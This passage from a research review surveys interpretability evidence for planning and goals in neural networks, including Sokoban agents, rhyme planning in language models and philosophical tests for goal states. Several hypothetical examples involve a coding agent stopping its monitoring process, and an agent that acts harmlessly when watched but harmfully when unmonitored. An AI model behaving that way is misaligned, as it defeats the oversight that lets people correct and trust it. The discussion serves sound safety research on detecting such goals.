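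|---|---|---|
| 160 and 410 million parameters, trained | Yes | Near-perfect |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, trained | No | Lower, but the algorithm could still be aligned |
| All four sizes, untrained | No | 100% |

An untrained model has no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied one. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. As the largest model trained, the most flexible map was near-perfect at every stage, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance did.

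The learned maps did not work in every case. One algorithm for comparing pairs copied the first object into its inner variable, and no map gave this algorithm an IIA much above 50%. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but Sutter and colleagues' maps were probably not flexible enough to represent it. In the language task, a map trained with one set of names had a low IIA on sentences with other names.

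### Linearity, simplicity and new inputs

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the construction in the proof. Many studies have found variables this way, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear form. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and small recurrent networks can store sequences in ways that linear maps miss. So a researcher who finds no linear match for a hidden goal can't conclude that the network doesn't implement that goal. Linear maps also don't prevent every false positive. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the maps partly learned the task.

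Another option is to prefer simple maps and simple algorithms. Geiger and colleagues point out that learning systems seem to tend toward compact solutions, so a simple algorithm that fits is more likely to predict what a network will do next. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Sutter and colleagues see no principled answer, and note that researchers who study probes never agreed on one either. A partial solution is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, much as Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on random labels. If the untrained copy reaches 95% and the trained network 97%, most of the accuracy comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned.

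Generalisation seems to me the wrong thing to give up, because it tests predictions that can fail. In the door example, a lookup table built from 0 to 3 pieces of cheese has no entry for 7 pieces, while the formula (u + v) ÷ 2 still gives the value of left.

<br>

Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed when tested on inputs with different names. Testing a map only on new examples of the same type is therefore a weak standard, and researchers should also test it on inputs that differ systematically from those used to produce it.

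Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction. In their view, a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, but most of these true claims explain nothing. A good explanation helps people predict what a system will do on untested inputs or after further training. They cite work by Huang and others on models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. The variables that the researchers found with linear maps helped predict how the models would handle variants of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

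To meet this standard, a researcher who claims that the CoinRun agent maximises coins could name the algorithm's inner variables, such as a value for each place the agent could go, and fit a linear map on some of the training levels. The researcher would then move the coin and copy in a higher value for its new location, without adjusting the map. If the agent changed course for the coin wherever it was, and the same procedure failed on an untrained copy of the network, the claim would describe something about the network that its ordinary behaviour does not show. The result would still cover only the kinds of level that the researcher tried.

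### Several explanations of one behaviour

Even sensible restrictions can leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) compares two methods. The first finds a circuit and then interprets it, while the second starts with an algorithm and searches for it in the network. Neither gave a unique answer in the paper's experiments. With the first method, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit allowed several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched different sets of directions within it.

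The agent with two doors has the same problem. An algorithm that computes only the difference between the two amounts of cheese, and goes left if it is positive, matches the network perfectly with v as its inner variable. So does one that computes how much cheese the agent would miss at each door and minimises that. Both use linear maps and still work with larger amounts.

Some of these rival explanations matter more than others. Maximising cheese and minimising missed cheese are arguably the same goal, because they always recommend the same door. Whether the agent compares two values or has only their difference is a real question about its mechanism. The agent's choice depends only on v, which favours the second option, but IIA is 100% for both.

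Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation, without requiring anyone to state it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, the two results should be equally likely, which gives a score near 1. If each network always resembles its own variant more, the score is 0.

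They calibrated the score on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same method had high scores. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of choosing the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

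If this works for larger models, researchers could study a small network and apply what they learn to a big one that works the same way. Using the score to decide whether two models share a goal would be risky, however, because it measures how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's. A second agent could have the same units u and v but go left when v is negative. Its hidden activations would be identical to the first agent's on every input, but it would always choose the door with less cheese.

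## Evidence that networks plan

A researcher who finds a representation inside an agent also has to show how the agent uses it. Studies of planning have come closest to showing this, especially in small agents that solve puzzles.

### Pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent is a recurrent network, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, so its activations have the same layout as the board.

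This agent has no built-in simulator of the game for trying out moves. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents still behave as if they plan. For example, they solve more levels when they have extra time before moving. Complicated rules of thumb could also produce this behavior, so Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on those evaluations.

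"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" uses linear probes to predict two things about each square of a Sokoban board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or "never". The right answers depend on what the agent later does, so the board alone doesn't contain them. Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the board.

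Across a whole board, the decoded arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes change as the agent computes. In one level, the decoded route first ran through a corridor where the agent could not get behind the box to push it. A few steps later, the agent had switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became better predictors of what it eventually did. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from hand-picked examples like the corridor, so it is weaker than the evidence that the agent has plans.

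To test whether the plans affect the agent's behavior, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random vectors of similar length.

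| What the researchers redirected | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The path of a box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's own path are weaker evidence than they appear. Success varied so much between the five sets of random vectors that at least one set must have worked in roughly 70% of levels at layer 3. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance make the short route look blocked to the agent. The box result at layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors almost never redirected the box.

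The probes satisfy recording, one of the four conditions of MIE. Adding "never" to the short route is an inhibition experiment, and adding a direction to the long route is a stimulation experiment. The success rates in the table are for both edits together, so they are evidence for the combined effect but do not show how much each edit contributed. It is uncertain whether the edits meet the matching condition, because their sizes came from the probe's weights and not from the range of activations in ordinary play. However, the agent went on to solve the level, and in the examples the decoded plan changed to a connected route along the longer path, which a crude disturbance would be unlikely to cause.

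Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in an agent with a different architecture, and preliminary signs of it in an agent playing a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

### How the parts build a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how another agent of the same type constructs its plans. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels without needing a probe and found that 59 of them store future movements. If a "box right" channel has a high value at some square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

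They tested this classification by erasing the channels' stored state from the previous step and letting the network recompute it from the current board. This keeps activations closer to their normal values than holding a channel at zero does. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased.

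The researchers also edited channels to change the agent's next move. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits along a probe's direction. For the channels that store the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had found a representation that was predictive but not causal. That seems too strong for the box probe, since edits along its direction worked nearly as often as edits to the channels.

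The main advance is their account of how the channels interact. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square, and it determines how the value at one square depends on the values around it. Some kernels start a route next to each box and each target. Others extend it, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. In a simplified corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, the plan needs "right" on squares 1 to 6, and it might grow like this:

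*start: squares 1 and 6*

*next update: squares 1, 2, 5 and 6*

*next update: squares 1 to 6*

If a wall blocks the corridor, the channel gets a negative value there. The kernels that extend routes then spread this negative value back along the route, which erases the route and lets an alternative emerge. When two routes compete for the same square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

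This account makes predictions that a list of 59 components could not. One is that removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels would leave competing routes active together, which happened in a test level. When the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, the agent's plan went through the wall. When they multiplied the kernels that extend routes by 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

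The account also helps with the problem of choosing parts. A quarter of this network would probably also pass MIE, but nobody could use it to predict what the agent would do if a wall appeared. The path channels allow such predictions because the weights between them correspond to recognisable steps, such as "one square further right".

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They found similar channels and kernels in four other networks they trained separately. Unlike language models, all of these networks have activations laid out like the game board, which makes a plan unusually easy to recognise.

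### A rhyme chosen in advance

Rhyming is a convenient test of planning in language models because the rhyme comes at the end of a line, but a poet has to prepare for it if the line is to make sense. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, credit Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of this kind, in 2025. Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

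The researchers had expected the model to improvise, picking words that made sense and choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line. They broke its activations down into features with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that approximates the model's MLPs using only a few features at a time. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

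Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to write "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the line's construction as well as its last word, removing the comparison with "like". When "rabbit" or "green" was inserted at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, inserting "green" worked only at the line break.

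These experiments cover inhibition, stimulation and recording, and include a check on the words before the rhyme. Their weak point is matching, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, whereas such features are normally zero or positive. Setting the "rabbit" feature to zero would have been a cleaner test. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the transcoder misses some plans or the model often writes without one. Outsiders can't check which, because Claude's parameters aren't public.

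### What counts as latent planning

The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" matters because a representation of a future word need not be a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but the task requires no planning. They therefore define latent planning, which takes place in a model's activations and not in its written reasoning, by two causal conditions. The model must have a representation of some future word or concept *t* that:

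1. causes the model to produce *t*, at least one word later than the next word (*forward planning*); and
2. causes the model to produce earlier words that make *t* fit (*backward planning*).

A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin at the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the representation meets the forward condition. It probably fails the backward condition, because predicting "is" doesn't depend on which city comes next.

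The backward condition adds to MIE the requirement that a feature also change the words leading up to "rabbit" so that "rabbit" will fit. A feature could lie on the causal path to "rabbit" simply because the model stored it early and used it late. If the feature also meets the backward condition, the model is using it more as a person would use a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model can choose "an" over the more common "a" only if it anticipates the noun. All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the two in between improved with size.

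Features for "accountant" were active in the larger models before they wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where a model had correctly written it, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had failed to write it. Multiplying random features by five didn't help. Zeroing or amplifying the noun features hardly affected "a", presumably because a model can write "a" by default.

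The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an", rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature while freezing the others, its effect became much weaker. The larger models also anticipate the number 1 when they choose "is" over "are" after "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", so they don't just treat "an accountant" as one long word.

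The ablation satisfies Matching reasonably well because zero is a natural value for a feature that is inactive on most inputs, but raising a feature to five times its usual activation may not. The result is good evidence of planning, but only one word ahead.

In couplets, the same models gave little sign of planning further ahead. The largest produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed features for the original sound at the end of the first line and amplified features for another, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which satisfies the forward condition. But the words before the new rhyme didn't make it any more likely than the original line's words did. The circuits suggest this is because the model writes most of the second line with little influence from the rhyme, and draws on the first line when it is close to the end.

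### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models and concluded, by contrast, that planning is universal in language models from about 1 billion parameters up. To change a rhyme from "pain" to "sick", they averaged the activations at the ends of first lines with each sound, took the difference between the two averages, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at the last word of a new first line. Most models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one.

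A model could produce this steering result without planning. The model has to rhyme with the last word of the first line, so changing the activations at that word is much like changing the prompt. A model that looked back for the rhyme only when choosing the rhyming word would respond the same way.

A second experiment examines the words before the rhyme. One model had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete the rest. In every model, the new ending had the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering gave similar results. The words before the rhyme had therefore made it more likely, as the backward condition requires.

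The experiment doesn't show how early the preparation began. The model might have taken the rhyme into account only from "enduring" onwards. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads, which influence the choice of words mainly towards the end of the line. This fits the late look back that Hanna and Ameisen describe. The two groups also used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while they measured whether the new line favoured the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words themselves. It seems most likely that small models commonly prepare for a rhyme over the last few words and plan a whole line much less often.

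In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) intervened at the line break to distinguish a model's memory of the first line from information it stores later. They ran 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying the activations at the line break in every layer produced the rhyme from the other run in 67% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but in no more than 7% in any of the other 13 models, which relied on the rhyme word itself throughout.

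In the largest model of each family, however, a linear probe could decode the coming rhyme from the line break. Two of these three models made almost no use of that information, but a team that relied on probes would have concluded that all three planned the rhyme at the line break.

In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Patching only what five attention heads carry from the rhyme word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. This study satisfies Matching better than the others because the copied activations came from real prompts, but it used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval around the 63% is 48% to 78%. Maar and colleagues also steered rhymes at the line break in Gemma 2 9B,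 so the shift isn't unique to one model or to large ones.

Even this doesn't amount to choosing "rabbit" in advance. Gemma may have copied the sound of the rhyme to the line break without selecting a specific word. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, so their experiment didn't test the backward condition.

### Looking ahead in stories

Planning a story would resemble pursuing a goal more than planning a rhyme would, because there are many ways to bring about a quarrel or a reconciliation. For *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each one by what it changed: a character's mind, a relationship between characters, or the world around them.

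Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was. But much of this information can be inferred from the story so far. Compared with similar predictors trained on representations of the text alone, the probes were reliably better only for the next event.

The researchers then steered OLMo, one of the four models, along a direction for social events, such as a change in a relationship. At one of the higher strengths, this raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. The same method failed in Gemma, even though the probes had worked better on Gemma than on OLMo. At high strengths, steering Gemma in either direction made social events rarer, and the text often degenerated. Even in OLMo, the steering stayed on for the whole story, so it may have made social events more likely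 throughout without altering any plan. Jung and colleagues say that they have not established an operative planning process.

All of the language-model studies meet the recording condition, since the activations differ according to what comes later. They differ on the rest:

| Study | Does changing the representation change the outcome? | Are the changed values natural? | Do earlier words prepare for the outcome? | How far does the result reach? |
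|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Yes | Not when suppressing features | Yes, in examples | Couplets in one closed model |
| Hanna and Ameisen, articles | Yes, for "an" | Probably, for ablation | Yes, by one word | One model family, short sentences |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Yes, in larger models | Doubtful | Little sign of it | One model family |
| Maar and colleagues | Yes, but mostly at the rhyme word | Uncertain | Yes, over an unknown distance | 23 models, two kinds of task |
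| Ma and Rui | At the line break, in one model of 14 | Yes | Untested | Five pairs of couplets |
| Jung and colleagues | In one of two models | Uncertain | Untested | Stories from a single prompt |

None of this work covers an agent that plans a long task on a computer. Probes have predicted the upcoming moves of a GPT-OSS-20B agent, but patching single layers never changed what the agent did.

### Plans without a known purpose

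The Sokoban agent is the best-understood planner among these networks, but its plans do not show what its goal is. In training, the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied gained 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 at every step. Three agents whose goals were to put boxes on targets, to end the level and to save steps could all have the same plan on an ordinary level, so decoding the route perfectly would not distinguish them.

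The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but the way it builds them rules out the explanation that it is trying to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't represent route length. The agent normally takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route.

They also call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning, and compare the values in its path channels to estimates of how good each move is. Targets attract routes and walls repel them, which shows what the planning process steers towards. But the experiments changed the routes, not how much reaching a target was worth. If the agent kept planning routes to targets after they became worthless, its planning would look more like a sophisticated habit.

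The same gap would remain if researchers could decode a coding agent's plans. If a company read the plan "find the monitoring process, stop it, run the job" in time, it could keep the monitor running, but it still would not know whether the agent was overzealous about running the job or trying to evade monitoring.

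## What makes an internal component a goal

An internal state that helps to produce an agent's behaviour could pass MIE without being a goal. For example, if an agent stops its monitor and then runs its job, one such state might register that the monitor is running, and another might hold the steps for stopping it. A third might work like a reflex, triggering a command to stop any slow process.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to explain AI systems through propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that a proposition like "it is hot outside" is true. He proposes a "thought log" that would list a system's attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

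Existing methods could fill in only some of these lines. Chalmers discusses causal tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers have used to find where a model stores facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris. He suggests that it could perhaps be extended to goals by studying outputs that begin "My goal is that". But this would find whatever produces the model's statements about its goals, which may not be what drives its actions.

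### The reading and the setting

Chalmers counts even a thermostat as having a goal, in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. A thermostat might have a reading of 60 degrees and a setting of 70. Both are temperatures, so they have the same kind of content, but they differ in their causes and effects.

According to Chalmers, theories of mental content rely on two kinds of principle. Under information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Under use principles, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. An information principle works well for the thermostat's reading, which follows the temperature of the room. But the setting stays at 70 however cold the room gets, so we need a use principle to identify it as a goal. Chalmers gives the classic one, which is roughly that a system desires something when it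 acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

Most probes detect information that a system holds. A probe trained on a thermostat to detect whether the room is at 70 degrees would pick out the temperature reading and ignore the setting. A probe for goals needs labels that specify which outcome the system is pursuing, and researchers can get those labels only by studying the system's behaviour or by giving it a goal themselves.

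### From conditions for belief to conditions for goals

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for an internal representation to count as a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. Three have natural counterparts for goals:

| Requirement | For a belief | For a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly true where the system should know the answer | None, since the outcome may not exist yet |
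| Coherence | It fits with the system's other beliefs | It fits with the system's plans and other goals |
| Uniformity | The same representation works across subjects | The same state guides behaviour across tasks |
| Use | It helps determine the output | It helps determine which action the system chooses, given its beliefs |

Goals have no counterpart to accuracy, because a goal isn't defective when it is unfulfilled. A chess player who is losing still has the goal of winning.

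Herrmann and Levinstein had practical reasons for looking inside models. A person choosing between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows reveals which they think is more likely, but nobody can pay a language model, and it might not care about money. The models they had in mind also did little except produce text. Agents now carry out long tasks with many tools, so researchers have far more behaviour to study.

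For a component to count as a goal, it seems reasonable to require three things:

1. *Outcome content:* the state specifies an outcome, and not just the next action or how things already are.
2. *Selection:* while the state stays the same, a change in the agent's beliefs leads it to choose different actions, which would bring about the outcome if the new beliefs were true.
3. *Redirection:* editing the state makes the agent pursue a different outcome competently, including in situations the experimenter did not use to design the edit.

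A reflex fails the selection test because it produces the same response whatever the agent believes about the consequences. Editing a plan changes the agent's route but not its destination, so a plan fails the redirection test. When Bush and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent's plans, the agent took a longer path but still solved the level.

Some philosophers require more of a desire. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a list of characteristics that includes taking pleasure in the outcome, believing that it is good, and having one's attention captured by information about it. On this view, a system has a desire if it has enough of these characteristics. Pleasure matters to whether a model has desires like ours, but we may not need to settle that to predict what an agent will do. Attention is easier to test. If a feature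 encodes the goal of evading monitors, amplifying that feature should make the agent attend more to text about monitoring.

### Telling a goal from a belief

Another small agent shows why redirection isn't enough. A corridor has cheese at one end and an apple at the other. The agent has three units:

*b = 1 if the cheese is on the right, −1 if it is on the left*

*g = 1*

*p = g × b*

It goes right if p is positive and left if p is negative, so it always finds the cheese. An experimenter can fix any of the units at a chosen value:

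| Edit | Cheese on the right | Cheese on the left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes right | Goes left |
| b fixed at 1 | Goes right | Goes right |
| p fixed at 1 | Goes right | Goes right |
| g fixed at −1 | Goes left | Goes right |

With g at −1, the agent finds the apple in both layouts, so g meets the redirection condition. Fixing either b or p at 1 sends the agent right in both layouts, although b is a belief about where the cheese is and p is a plan to go right. To tell b and p apart, the experimenter has to change g as well. With b fixed at 1 and g at −1, the agent goes left, where it would find the apple if its belief were true. With p fixed at 1, the agent goes right whatever the value of g.

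A further problem is that an agent that wants the apple and knows where everything is behaves like one that wants the cheese but believes the cheese and apple are in each other's places. Suppose the experimenter reverses b in every layout, so that it is −1 when the cheese is on the right and 1 when the cheese is on the left. The agent now finds the apple every time, as it did when g was −1.

The information principle helps distinguish the belief b from the goal g, because moving the cheese changes b but not g. If the agent also answers questions about where the cheese is, and its answers depend on b, then reversing b will make them wrong but reversing g will not. A researcher who has found a direction that redirects a coding agent should therefore ask the agent factual questions while the edit is in place. If the agent then names the wrong process as the monitor, the edit probably changed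 a belief.

Like h3 in the earlier toy agent, g is a standing condition unless something can change it, such as outcome devaluation or an instruction to fetch the apple.

### The mouse with a movable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which researchers apparently edited the goal of a maze-solving network. The network was one of the simulated mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained earlier with cheese in the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

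Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was. They could often send the mouse to a square of their choice by setting the activations in these channels by hand, or by copying them from a run with the cheese in another place. The mouse still had to find its way through the maze, so the edit didn't simply specify a series of moves. But control was only partial, and it was weaker for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

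These channels resemble b more than g. They carry information about the cheese's position, and editing them is much like making the mouse believe the cheese has moved. A mouse that wants cheese should then go to the new place. Editing its goal would instead make it go to the corner, or to some other object, while its information about the cheese stayed correct.

Insisting on the distinction may be wrong in such a simple network. If the mouse uses the cheese's position only to go there, the same state may both represent that position and set the mouse's destination. The distinction would matter if the mouse also had to avoid the cheese in some mazes. A state that recorded only the position would not depend on whether the mouse had to reach or avoid the cheese, while a state that set the destination would.

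The result is still a useful template for experiments on goals. It shows that an edit can change where an agent ends up without impairing its navigation. It also shows that one network can have more than one destination, since the agent was still drawn toward the corner when the researchers edited the information about the cheese.

### Why behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede argue that studying a model's internals can't settle what attitudes it has unless researchers also observe its behaviour in many contexts. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides what the lawyer says and has to be fairly coherent, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. Unlike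 belief, though, it depends on what is practically at stake.

A model that plays a villain may choose its words to bring about the villain's ends for as long as the story lasts, and an instruction can give an agent a goal for a single job. To find out whether a goal extends beyond the role or the job, a researcher has to change the setting. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the prompt, the tools available to the model, how much of the earlier conversation it can see, and its training.

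They also describe a case from neuroscience in which observing behaviour led researchers to a mechanism. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had studied them using signals that covered the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly correspond to communication with other fish, while prey produces narrower ones. When they tested narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. Similarly, a team that searches for an agent's goals using only short questions and answers could miss a mechanism that operates during long tasks.

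Friedman and Duede discuss a study in which Williams compared the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention with two kinds of internal representation in language models: function vectors, which carry a task from examples in the prompt to a new case, and features that promote particular words later in the output. Both could have abstract content and concern words at least ten tokens ahead. Williams was less sure that they involved commitment, because a rhyme the model had not chosen could still influence how it wrote the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a plan B in mind and let it affect how they carry out plan A. Observing what the model does when plan A becomes impossible would help decide between these readings.

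Friedman and Duede's argument supports the selection and redirection conditions, because checking either one requires observing what the agent does. But they go too far in suggesting that scientists can address many of the most pressing questions about language models without examining the models' internals. They accept that a model might change its behaviour when it detects that it is being observed. If so, a harmless agent and one waiting to do harm in an unmonitored session could behave identically in every test that anyone is willing to run. Their internal states might provide the only available evidence of the difference.

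### A thousand networks and no common code

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is a goal inside a model to find. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved classifying points. They then used a second classifier to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights. When there were enough networks for a meaningful test, neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

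The experiment is a weak test of goals in the sense that matters here, because a network that sorts points into two classes doesn't choose between means to an outcome. But even if we call the tasks goals, a failure to read them across networks doesn't imply that they can't be found in each one. Take a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input x by both:

*output = w₂ × w₁ × x*

Suppose one task is to keep the sign of the input and the other is to reverse it. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both keep the sign, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) reverse it. Each weight averages zero for both tasks, and no linear classifier can correctly sort all four pairs by task. But multiplying the two weights shows which task a network performs.

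A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply two weights. Larger networks are harder because their hidden units can appear in any order without changing what the network does. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a classifier that reads raw weights would have to learn that the order is irrelevant from at most 1,000 examples. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limitations of their classifier might explain the result, but note that both types of classifier failed. A useful control would be to train the same classifiers to predict a simpler property of each network, such as its output for one fixed input. If they failed at that too, we could conclude little from their failure to identify the task.

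The result counts against a universal goal detector trained on one collection of networks and applied to an unrelated one. Anyone who proposes such a detector has to show that it works on separately trained networks. A researcher who edits a state in a single agent and observes its behavior doesn't need to assume that the method transfers between networks.

### One goal, many mechanisms

The experiment illustrates multiple realizability, the idea that different mechanisms can have the same function. Two mice might both seek cheese, one by following a map and the other by following its nose. Each still has a mechanism, just as we can explain how a particular car moves even though other cars have different types of engine. But an explanation of one may not apply to another.

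Rajcic and Søgaard add that even a single system may have several algorithms for pursuing the same goal. This is a bigger problem because the agent's behaviour could then have a consistent aim without any single component meeting the uniformity condition. For example, if an agent evades monitors in coding tasks through one set of features and in customer service through another, editing the first set will leave the second intact. Researchers can test for this by finding an edit that redirects the agent in one kind of task and applying it unchanged in others.

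### Goals that depend on the surroundings

Another of their objections rests on externalism, the view that what a goal is about depends partly on things outside the agent. A mouse may learn to look for something yellow in a maze where the only yellow thing is cheese. An astronaut on the way to the Evening Star is on the way to Venus, whether or not she knows it. Inspecting the internal states of the mouse or the astronaut would not fully reveal what their goals are about.

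Chalmers's programme already allows for this, because he derives attitudes from a system's computations together with relevant facts about its environment. The externalist point affects how researchers should describe a goal state, but the state itself can still be inside the system. Researchers can also still run experiments. If they put a yellow block in the maze along with some white cheese, a mouse with an internal state for "yellow" should go to the block. The description closest to what the agent can detect is usually better for predicting behaviour in new surroundings.

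For safety, a company needs to know both what an agent's internal states represent and how its behavior affects oversight. An agent might have the goal of stopping any process that slows its job, and the company's monitor might be such a process. If none of the agent's internal states are about oversight, a search for features related to escaping oversight would find nothing, even though the agent would disable the monitor every time. A company that looks only for the goal of evading oversight may therefore overlook a serious problem, because an agent with a different goal can have the same effect on oversight.

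### Neurons that track progress

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found neurons in mice that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that the mice don't need to represent a goal explicitly, because they represent their progress within a task structure that can lead to several outcomes.

Neurons like these would fail the outcome-content condition if they only indicated how much of the task remained, just as a progress bar at 50% doesn't identify the file that is downloading. But finding such neurons is no evidence that nothing else determines the destination. A mouse that is halfway to a reward must have some state, or combination of states, that makes it head for this place rather than another.

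That combination could be spread over the whole representation of the task, in which case looking for a separate goal neuron would be a mistake. The redirection condition allows for this because it applies to sets of parts as well as single parts. Experiments would count against an internal goal if they showed that the mouse finds its way by local rules, such as "turn left at the striped wall", and that no internal edit makes it pursue a new destination by a new route.

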